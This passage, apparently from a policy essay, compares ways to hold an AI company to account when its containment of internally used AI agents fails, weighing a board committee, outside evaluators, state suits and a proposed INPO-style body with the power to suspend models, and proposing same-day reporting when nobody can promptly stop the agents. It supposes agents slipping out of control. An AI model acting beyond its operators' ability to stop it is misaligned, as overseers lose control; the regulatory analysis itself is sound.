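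Under the September pledge, the matter would end with a committee of the company's own board. An evaluator with METR's rights could publish the result, and a state could sue if the company had told the public that its containment was sound. Thomas's proposed body could suspend a model or impose fines with the force of federal law, and the federal agency could sue if the body failed to act. But Thomas's example concerns a company that deploys a model without completing the required tests, while the danger here comes from agents the company uses internally, so the law would have to cover those too.

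The body would also have to act faster than INPO did, because an AI company could replace a faulty system several times in the time Peach Bottom's executives spent resisting INPO's warnings. A sensible rule might give the company 30 days to fix lesser faults in private, but require the team to call the regulator the same day if it finds that nobody can promptly stop the agents.
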